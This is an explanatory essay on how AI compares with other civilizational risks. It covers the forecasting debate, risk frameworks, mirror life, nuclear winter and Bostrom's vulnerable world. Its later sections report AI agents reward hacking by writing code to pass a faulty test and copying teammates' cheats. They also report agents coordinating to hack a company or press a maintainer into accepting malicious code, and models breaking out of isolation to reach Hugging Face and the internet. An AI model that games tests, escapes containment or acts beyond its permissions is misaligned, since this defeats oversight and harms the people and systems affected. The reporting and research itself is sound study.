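The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's main reply to the first essay, came out in 2025 and disputes six claims. The blogger Scott Alexander was its principal author.

The group first denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, because the boldest users determine how fast it spreads. A hospital may take years to approve a diagnostic tool while its doctors consult ChatGPT without asking for permission. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update, but millions of people were soon relying on it for facts again. The most important users in the group's scenario are governments, armed forces and AI companies, and the companies can use a new model immediately.

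Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) answers that having access to AI is different from using it for serious work. In one survey, only about 12 per cent of American doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. This is a fair point about doctors, but not about AI companies, which have strong reasons to use their own models heavily.

The two sides also disagree about speed limits. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. The AI Futures Project infers that development was slow because today's AI learns inefficiently, and that AI could help fix this. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving a system's design cannot remove the obstacles outside it. For instance, a drug designed by AI still has to go through a trial.

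The third dispute is over whether superintelligence is a meaningful idea. The group argues that a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a human, even if people disagree about how to measure size. It also sees no reason why human performance should be the limit. In forecasting world events, carefully selected amateurs have outperformed pundits, and teams with better software have outperformed the amateurs. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that this misses their point, since they count tools as part of human ability and expect people with AI to keep improving. To test that claim, someone would have to decide in advance which tools the human team may use.

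In discussing control without alignment, the group contrasts ordinary computer security with espionage. A company can assume that its email filter isn't plotting against it, but a spy agency has to worry about its staff's loyalty as well as its locks. The group thinks control methods will work on systems near human level and gain valuable time, but will fail against much more capable ones.

It also rejects the category of speculative risk. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the website Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of one before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. In early 2020 many people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as too uncertain to act on. This objection is persuasive, because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to act on risks that also lack a precise model, such as the erosion of social trust.

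Finally, the group objects to delaying preparation for what comes after the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Even if the danger is 25 or 100 years away, acting early may be easier, as it would have been with antibiotic resistance.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the reply "mostly talks past us" and declined to answer it point by point. But they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

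### Predictions that could settle the dispute

The two sides found more to agree on when they jointly wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. They used "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until it approaches strong AGI, and that strong AGI in use within a decade would not be normal at all. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that nobody should give current AI control of critical systems.

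| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Not soon, and only after long experience in the real world | Three authors' median dates in 2025 were 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| What happens as AI automates AI research? | Gradual progress, held back by a lack of real-world data | A rapid jump in abilities |
| What will high benchmark scores mean for jobs? | Little; people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | More; some research benchmarks show how close automation is |
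| When will AI handle everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, without spectacular errors? | Probably much later than ten years from now | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten |
| Can AI far outdo skilled people at forecasting elections or at persuading others against their own interests? | No | Probably, though forecasting may have less room for improvement |
| Will control work without alignment? | Yes, alongside society's other defences | Only for weaker systems |

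New benchmark records are weak evidence for either view, because both sides expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing tests within a few years. Automated AI research would be more informative, especially if the resulting models quickly became reliable at work outside the laboratory.

The earliest test of the normal-technology view will come in 2027, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). If it arrives then, the view will have failed. If it doesn't, Kokotajlo will have been wrong about the date, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction will take much longer to confirm because it covers decades.

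## What makes a technological risk civilizational rather than local

An AI accident, however capable the system, would threaten civilization only if the damage spread far beyond where it began. Few disasters do that. Two teams of researchers have tried to explain why some do, one by looking at what breaks and how the damage spreads, and the other by looking at the defences a threat would have to get through.

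### Critical systems and how failures spread

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides a global catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent it or limit the damage. If a large asteroid were approaching, for example, people might be unable to deflect it. The impact would throw up dust, which winds would carry around the planet, and the loss of sunlight would ruin the food supply.

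A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. One list of such systems starts at the lowest level with physical conditions and natural cycles, such as those of water and carbon. Above these are human cells and organs, and then the systems that supply food, health care, water and electricity. Nobody could live without the lower levels, while the upper levels keep the population at its present size. A long failure in the upper levels might also cause unrest that does more harm than the failure itself.

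Most failures of a critical system stay small because nothing spreads them. Wind and water can carry dust or poison a long way, but the material thins out as it travels. Viruses and computer worms don't have this limit because they replicate. They also spread much faster through networks that people have built, as a virus does when an infected passenger boards an airliner. Avin and colleagues also count ideas among the things that spread this way, since instructions for making a pathogen at home could reach many people who would never have worked them out on their own.

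The last part of the scheme covers people and institutions. Before the Fukushima accident, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it, so they had little incentive to be strict. Avin and colleagues still class the accident as local. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, but damage to a reactor in one country does not spread to reactors in others.

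Sorting threats this way can reveal shared remedies. An asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war have different causes, but all three might dim the Sun for years, so research on producing food without much sunlight would help against any of them. However, the scheme doesn't include how likely each threat is, and a planner with a limited budget needs at least a rough idea of that.

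### Three barriers and a product

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three barriers that a threat must pass to wipe out humanity. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, and response stops it from becoming global. If both fail, resilience may still keep some people alive and able to rebuild. The probability of extinction from a given threat is therefore a product:

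p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the chance that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe within some period, such as this century. *g* is the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Take an invented threat, purely as an illustration, with a 10 per cent chance of starting, a 5 per cent chance of then going global and a 2 per cent chance of then finishing off the survivors:

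10% × 5% × 2% = 0.01%

If the three factors are 10%, 5% and 2%, their product is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. If better policies halve each factor, the product falls to 0.00125%, one-eighth of the original. Halving any single factor halves the total, whether it falls from 10% to 5% or from 2% to 1%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore conclude that planners should ask which factor they can halve the most times with a given budget, instead of comparing percentage points. For a large asteroid, they would skip the middle factor, *g*, because the impact would be global almost at once, so *g* is close to 1 and hardly anything could reduce it. Spending on asteroid deflection or food security would do more good.

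The formula is about extinction, but it can also cover the collapse of civilization if *e* instead stands for the chance that a global catastrophe brings down organised society across much of the world. That chance must be at least as high as the original *e*, because extinction would end organised society too.

Multiplying the three factors is correct even when they influence one another, because *g* and *e* are conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier barriers have already failed. But estimating each factor separately, as an average over all circumstances, can give the wrong result. Suppose the world is equally likely to be cooperative or hostile this century. The factors are 5, 2 and 1 per cent in a cooperative world and 15, 8 and 3 per cent in a hostile one, where catastrophes are both more likely to start and harder to stop. The averages are still 10, 5 and 2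 per cent, which again give a risk of 0.01 per cent. But the actual risk is 0.001 per cent in the cooperative world and 0.036 per cent in the hostile one, which averages to 0.0185 per cent, nearly twice as high.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such background conditions risk factors. They use the deadliest accident in aviation to show how one failure can disable the defences against another. In 1977 a bomb at an airport in the Canary Islands forced airliners to divert to Tenerife. Parked planes blocked the taxiway there, so departing aircraft had to taxi along the runway, where two jumbo jets collided, killing 583 people. A measure can also strengthen one defence and weaken another. For instance, travel restrictions may slow a pandemic but delay the research that would make the disease survivable.

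### Five tests for a technology

Neither team reduces its scheme to a checklist, but together they suggest five tests:

- The harm has a scaling mechanism, so it can multiply or travel until it reaches most of the world.
- It damages systems that nearly everyone depends on, such as food, public health or electricity.
- It spreads faster than people can recognise it and respond.
- Small groups or individuals can get the technology cheaply.
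- People could not easily reverse the damage, even once they understood it.

A technology does not have to pass all five tests to be a civilizational risk, but it must pass two. Without a scaling mechanism a harm stays local, and a worldwide harm that does not damage essential systems is a nuisance. The other three tests affect the odds of disaster. Cheap access makes it more likely that someone will start one, speed leaves too little time to respond, and lasting damage weakens the survivors. CFCs, for example, spread slowly but would have harmed people everywhere, whereas the CrowdStrike update spread worldwide in minutes but technicians could undo it.

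### Bhopal

The worst industrial accident in history, the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, stayed local. On the night of 2 December, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant and set off a runaway reaction. About 40 tonnes of gas, mostly methyl isocyanate, escaped and drifted over the city. Managers had shut off the tank's refrigeration, and workers had disconnected the flare tower meant to burn off escaping gas. The state government attributed 3,787 deaths to the gas, and other estimates exceed 15,000. More than half a million people were injured, many permanently.

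Bhopal meets the speed test, since people began dying within hours, and the harm to its victims was irreversible. But it had no scaling mechanism, because the gas thinned out as it spread and broke down on contact with moisture, and the leak did not cause leaks elsewhere. Few people outside the region depended on the plant. The rest of India could send doctors, and other countries could tighten their own rules, as the United States did in 1986 with a law that requires local emergency plans for chemical accidents.

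The death toll alone is a poor guide to whether a hazard is civilizational. A laboratory leak that infects six people with a new and highly contagious virus may be more dangerous than a local accident that kills more people, because those six infections could become millions.

### Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter

A single nuclear bomb does local harm. The one that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 killed perhaps 140,000 people by the end of that year, but trams were running on part of the city's network three days after the blast, and help came from outside. The size of nuclear arsenals, the way wars escalate, and possibly the climate could turn such local destruction into a global catastrophe.

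The number of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and is roughly 12,000 today. Using one could lead to the use of many through escalation. A government that believes missiles are coming has only minutes to decide whether to launch its own before they are destroyed. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this kind of scaling leverage, because a few decisions can release enormous force. People have many chances to interrupt an epidemic because it grows in many small steps, but they might have only one or two chances to interrupt a nuclear war.

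Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that nuclear weapons can lead to disaster by different routes. In one of their scenarios, a false alarm starts a nuclear war, and the smoke makes farming impossible. In another, a conventional proxy war turns nuclear, and people survive the cold that follows, but civilization never recovers. More reliable sensors would help prevent the false alarm but would do little about the proxy war, which needs diplomacy.

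Scientists still disagree about how severe the climate effects of nuclear war would be. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could cool the interiors of continents far below freezing, even in summer. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed climate model and argued that the cooling would be much milder. Alan Robock and colleagues renewed the concern in 2007 by simulating a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They assumed that five million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and found a global cooling of about 1.25°C that lasted for years.

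The result depends on assumptions about how much of a city burns, how much soot the fires make, and how high the soot rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the fires themselves in 2018 and found that most of the soot would stay low, so the climate would barely change. Robock's group replied that Reisner's team had chosen a target with too little to burn and so had missed the firestorms that would carry soot upwards. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment. Sagan had also warned that the Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 might disrupt the climate well beyond the Gulf, but their smoke stayed low and the effects were regional. This was only a partial test, because the fires were at desert oil wells rather than in cities.

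The dispute over how high the soot would rise matters most for countries outside the war. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, assuming that countries stopped trading food. If the soot stays low, the war would still be the worst disaster in history, but countries such as Brazil or New Zealand might keep their harvests and governments. Even a modest chance of severe cooling makes nuclear war a civilizational risk. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a technology can be extremely dangerous without being cheap to acquire.

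### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left hand and a right hand. All known life uses the same set of forms, such as right-handed DNA and proteins made from left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would have every such molecule reversed.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, argued that nobody should create them. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). The viruses that normally prey on bacteria could not infect it, and many other predators might be unable to digest it. It might therefore spread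 through soil and water as well as through people, animals and crops. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species.

The group calls its analysis "necessarily uncertain", and nobody can test it directly without making the organism. A mirror bacterium could not use much of the food that ordinary bacteria live on, which might slow its growth, although the group thinks it would find enough. Most of the members began as sceptics, however, and changing their minds meant that some of them had to give up a research goal.

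If Adamala and colleagues are right, mirror bacteria would clearly pass three of the tests. They would multiply without help, harm the food supply and public health together, and be impossible to remove from the wild. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some places, but the researchers see no way to use them across whole ecosystems. It is less clear how fast the bacteria would spread. They fail the access test for now, because making them would take large investments and major technical advances. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years before scientists might be able to make them.

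The three-factor formula helps explain why Adamala and colleagues emphasized prevention. If nobody could contain a released mirror bacterium, *g* would be high and hard to halve, as it is for the asteroid. But the chance of a release depends entirely on people, and it is zero as long as the organism does not exist. They therefore recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and said funders should refuse to support it. They wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, since these cannot reproduce and may be useful as longer-lasting drugs.

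The warning had an unusually quick effect on scientists and official advisers. Follow-up discussions included a conference in Paris and a technical workshop in Manchester, according to slides from the US National Academies. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. It also reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, and SBS's *'Existential threat'* lists mirror life as one of the reasons.

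It has been harder to decide where research should stop. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rates the risks from mirror molecules as low and those from a self-replicating mirror organism as extraordinarily high, and calls for governments to agree on red lines well before anyone can build one. But useful research on the molecules also brings scientists closer to making an organism. The WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists would ban one key component of a mirror cell, so that the ban would apply long before the last step in building one. At a 2026 panel in Geneva, Gérard Escher argued for narrow red lines of this sort over broad global frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened a working group to draft recommendations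 for governments.

Most of this is still advice, not law. The UK's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, and the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told The Biologist that he was disappointed not to see an immediate moratorium. But Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the EU, the US and China all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. This precedent is hopeful but limited, because it is much easier to persuade a few dozen laboratories to give up a distant goal than to persuade an industry to give up a profitable product.

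### Self-replicating nanotechnology

A hazard can pass nearly every test and still never appear. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of large molecules that could assemble almost anything, including copies of themselves. If one machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and every copy did the same, the number would double 36 times in ten hours:

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

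Given enough raw material, hypothetical self-replicating nanomachines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. This prospect, known as "grey goo", would be a civilizational risk because the machines could spread by copying themselves, they would consume the living world on which everyone depends, and nobody could reverse the damage.

Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that self-replicating nanomachines consuming the biosphere would give off a great deal of heat, and that they would need about 20 months to finish if they worked slowly enough to hide it. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, doubted that anyone could build such machines. He argued that the tiny arms meant to place each atom would be too thick to fit together in such a small space, and that the atoms would stick to them. Eric Drexler answered that living cells already build complex molecules without such arms.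 In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix added that a factory would not need machines that could roam and feed themselves, because fixed equipment would be simpler and more efficient.

Four decades after Drexler's book, nobody has built a self-replicating machine of this kind. The tests measure how bad a technology would be if it existed and escaped, not whether anyone can make it. In the formula, *g* and *e* may be high while *c* stays near zero. Mirror bacteria are a more serious worry because ordinary bacteria already show that a microbe can feed, multiply and spread around the world, while no working machine provides similar evidence for grey goo.

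### AI on the five tests

AI is already in wide use, so the uncertainty is about what future systems will be able to do. Wide use is enough to meet some of the tests for a civilizational risk, even if AI never becomes much more capable.

AI can turn a local failure into a widespread one because so many organisations use the same models. Suppose ten hospitals each rely on an AI system with a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. If the systems are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion. If all ten use the same model and a single fault disables it everywhere, the chance is 1 in 100. The average is 0.1 hospital failures a day in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at averages would miss that when the shared model fails, patients can't go to another of the ten hospitals instead.

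| Test | What widespread deployment can do | What would take more capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling mechanism | One fault, or one trick that fools a model, affects everyone who uses it | Systems copy themselves to new computers faster than people can remove them |
| Damage to shared systems | Services fail where they rely on AI and have no fallback | Systems break into or take over services that never relied on them |
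| Speed | Automated decisions do harm before a supervisor notices | Systems adapt to each countermeasure and stay ahead of the response |
| Cheap access | Anyone can download an open-weight model and misuse whatever abilities it has | A downloaded model lets a novice make a weapon that could kill millions |
| Difficulty of reversal | Nobody can recall downloaded copies, but operators can usually replace a faulty service | Systems prevent people from shutting them down or correcting them |

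AI deployment alone clearly meets the criteria of scaling and cheap access. Whether it could damage shared systems depends on choices organisations are still making. A bank that keeps trained staff and a second supplier will get through a week-long AI outage, but one that has dismissed its staff may not. As long as most services can still run without AI, a worldwide failure would cause severe disruption rather than collapse.

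Reversal is the test that separates the two columns most sharply. An ordinary software fault doesn't resist repair, and a system that did would also undermine the last of the three barriers described by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. Remote villages and submarine crews might survive a pandemic because a virus can't deliberately seek them out. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' example of an AI catastrophe, a system learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives. They class this as an "agency risk", in which a deliberate actor tries to reach everybody. Such an actor could anticipate the survivors' plans. This would raise *e* as well as *g*, which few other technologies could do.

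It also needs abilities far beyond those that make a shared model fragile, and the opposing views of AI disagree about the probability of *c*. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool can dismiss most of the right-hand column but should still take the left-hand one seriously. Keeping manual procedures and using more than one model would help with the left-hand column, but would do little against a system that could attack the alternatives too.

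### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The tests apply to one technology at a time, whereas Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers inventions as a whole. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and many have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, but people can't uninvent a technology once they have drawn it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

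Bostrom thought that luck explained much of the record so far. Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by passing electricity through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could hardly have banned glass and metal, and out of billions of people a few would have wanted to destroy a city. He describes four types of dangerous discovery:

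| Type | How the discovery leads to devastation | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It carries a hidden risk, so people cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment converts the Earth into a strange form of matter |
| 1 | It makes mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs that anyone could make |
| 2a | It gives powerful states a reason to use destructive force | Weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation |
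| 2b | It gives millions of people a reason to do slight damage that adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |

Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, is a near precedent for the hidden risk. Scientists expected the bomb to release energy equal to about six million tonnes of TNT, but it released about 15 million because they had misunderstood how one form of lithium would behave. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the error was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

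Bostrom does not say that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident it is false. It is also hard to refute, because a long run of beneficial inventions does not rule out a later one that destroys civilization. His argument about remedies is easier to assess. He argues that stopping all technological progress would itself be a disaster, though giving up a few dangerous lines of research may be sensible. Changing people's motives would do little. If a single person acting alone could destroy civilization, halving the number who want to would still leave plenty, and he estimates that it would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent.

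That leaves two general remedies. States would need policing good enough to stop almost any individual from preparing an attack, and the world would need a global authority able to stop states from attacking each other or refusing to cooperate. Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. He suggests governments might have to build such a system in advance and keep it on standby, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

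The main objection is that these remedies could themselves cause a catastrophe. Bostrom concedes much of this. Surveillance on this scale could protect a dictatorship from rebellion, and if a harmful ideology took control of a world government, no rival country would be left to demonstrate a better way. A permanent tyranny would be an existential risk by Bostrom's own definition, because it would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A government considering the panopticon would have to weigh the danger of creating it against a danger that may not exist. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of the idea, Hanson (2018) was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

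Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* adds that oppression may produce the people the system is supposed to catch. The effect is named after a young scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for how common it is. Ćirković proposes reducing extremism by limiting totalitarianism. That would be worth doing for other reasons, but Bostrom estimates that having fewer would-be destroyers lowers the risk only slightly.

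Ćirković's other proposal is more promising. He thinks researchers should map which technologies lead to which others, so that they can identify the black balls and avoid drawing them. A complete map looks far out of reach, but the scientists who warned about mirror life did something like this for one small area of research. They identified a danger at least a decade away, traced the steps that lead to it, and asked their colleagues to stop before reaching it. This didn't require mass surveillance because so few laboratories could attempt the work, but the UN's scientific advisers expect further progress to make it cheaper and allow more people to try.

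## Whether AI is a source of harm or an amplifier

Much of the disagreement about AI is over the factual question of whether it is a source of harm or an amplifier of existing hazards. If AI is an amplifier, it makes those hazards more likely or worse, but the harm still starts with something else, such as a thief or a hostile state. If it is a source, it can cause harm that no person intended. Governments can deal with an amplifier mainly by strengthening defences they already have, but to deal with a source they must also control the AI systems themselves.

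Recent evidence falls into three categories. The first is misuse, where AI acts as an amplifier because people use it to do familiar kinds of harm. The second is unrequested action, where AI is a source of harm because a system does something harmful that nobody asked for. The third is harmful interaction, where a group of AI systems causes harm that its members would not have caused alone. This category is harder to classify, because part of the cause is how people connected the systems.

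A single incident can belong to more than one category. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes three incidents from the past year. OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company, Anthropic agents worked together while pressing the maintainer of open-source software to accept malicious code, and a hacking group split its campaign among several AI agents to get around safeguards. All three involved groups of agents, but the hacking group's campaign was also misuse because people chose the goal. OpenAI, by contrast, had not told its agents to attack the other company.

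### People using AI for familiar attacks

Cyberattacks provide the clearest recent evidence of misuse. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers used software that directs AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in a network. Developers originally made such software so that organisations could test their own defences, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers now run it on cheap open models, or on commercial models reached through illegal resellers. They reportedly used one of these tools in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

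The agents work faster than human attackers who lack these tools, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents are also easy to detect for now because they make so many attempts, though future tools may be stealthier.

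AI can make familiar attacks a much larger problem by increasing their number. Suppose a gang can try 200 organisations a month and gets into 1 per cent of them, which is two. If AI agents let it try 4,000 at the same success rate, it gets into 40. The attacks are no more sophisticated, and fixing the weakness protects an organisation as well as before. But the investigators and repair teams who could cope with two break-ins a month may not cope with 40.

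The rise is recent. In late September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were already issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable increase in attacks. The phrase "marked rise" also doesn't specify how large the increase was, and defenders may notice noisy AI agents more often than quiet human intruders. Still, an increase is consistent with what David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, had predicted. He thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because organisations cannot yet rely on AI systems to defend networks without supervision.

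The NCSC describes the danger in terms close to the definition of an amplifier. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find long-neglected flaws on a huge scale (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). In its annual review, the agency similarly expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but probably not to change their goals fundamentally (NCSC, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

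An amplifier could still become a civilizational risk if it made attacks on essential systems common enough. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns in its headline of AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years, and the agency published another warning in December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Both warnings are forecasts. The attacks seen so far have stolen data and disrupted organisations, but none has brought down a whole country's services.

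### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams and build on one another's output, so a fault in one can affect the rest. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads this way. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, each a single session in which an AI model submitted work. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing the design and predictions before seeing any results.

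Each agent received a programming problem and some tests to check its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test questions, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

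In the team experiments, agents could also open a file that showed their teammates' code. An automatic check had usually labelled each piece of code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. The results below come from three experiments with the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem only, working alone | 7% |
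| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat with the label "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row read the code instead of relying on the tests, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A third of the agents who then saw the cheat still copied it.

In one experiment, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file of teammates' work was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not.

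Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. The label may act as permission, or the file may show agents a method that works. There is evidence for both. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label matters, but most agents still copied.

Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the round after the first planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. The rate was 44 per cent among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 per cent.

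The outbreak in the networks then stopped, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on cheating on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had first seen an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's written notes, the rate was 39 per cent, not much above 32. The habit therefore mostly ended with the conversation, which is reassuring unless companies give their agents long shared memories.

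Vaid's experiments are good evidence that connections between agents can cause misbehaviour in models that rarely misbehave alone, and that testing one agent at a time will miss it, but they tell us little about how often this happens in working companies. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and a faulty test made it impossible to succeed honestly, which is unusual in real work. Every task was a programming exercise, so the harm was limited to bad answers. About four-fifths of the agents also ran on the same model.

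An accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Contagious cheating is therefore not inevitable in AI agents. Claude may not be immune in other settings, though, because a different team found that an earlier version copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

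A case study at Google DeepMind answers one of the doubts about Vaid's design, because nobody planted the cheat. As tbreak reports, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues gave 100 agents 71 unproved mathematical statements to work on in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. One agent found a flaw in a simplified proof checker, and fake proofs then spread through the agents' shared library to all the remaining open problems in 27 minutes. Other agents examined the fakes, warned their peers, refused to continue and filed complaints without being prompted by people. But Vaid notes that they had no means of stopping the cheating themselves.

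A comparable failure in a bank or a power company might do real damage, but no such case is known. Anthropic expects that agents may interact with one another more often than people interact with agents or with other people, and that this could happen before anyone understands how to make those interactions go well. If so, companies are about to create the problem seen in the laboratory on a much larger scale. Vaid suggests ordinary engineering remedies, such as accepting work only after it passes hidden tests and ensuring that warnings from honest agents reach the team before the work is accepted.

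### Systems doing what nobody asked

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full risk, but had not told them to target Hugging Face. The models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of Hugging Face's, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

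Other companies had similar trouble that summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The models had internet access by mistake, so they did not break out of isolation. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems. Martin reports that the methods were basic in most of these cases, such as reusing exposed login details.

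In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Monitors detected it, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it fixed the error. The company described the pause and its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access and tests the barriers by having teams of models try to break out. If a model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. When staff order a halt, a research model's output stops within 35 seconds.

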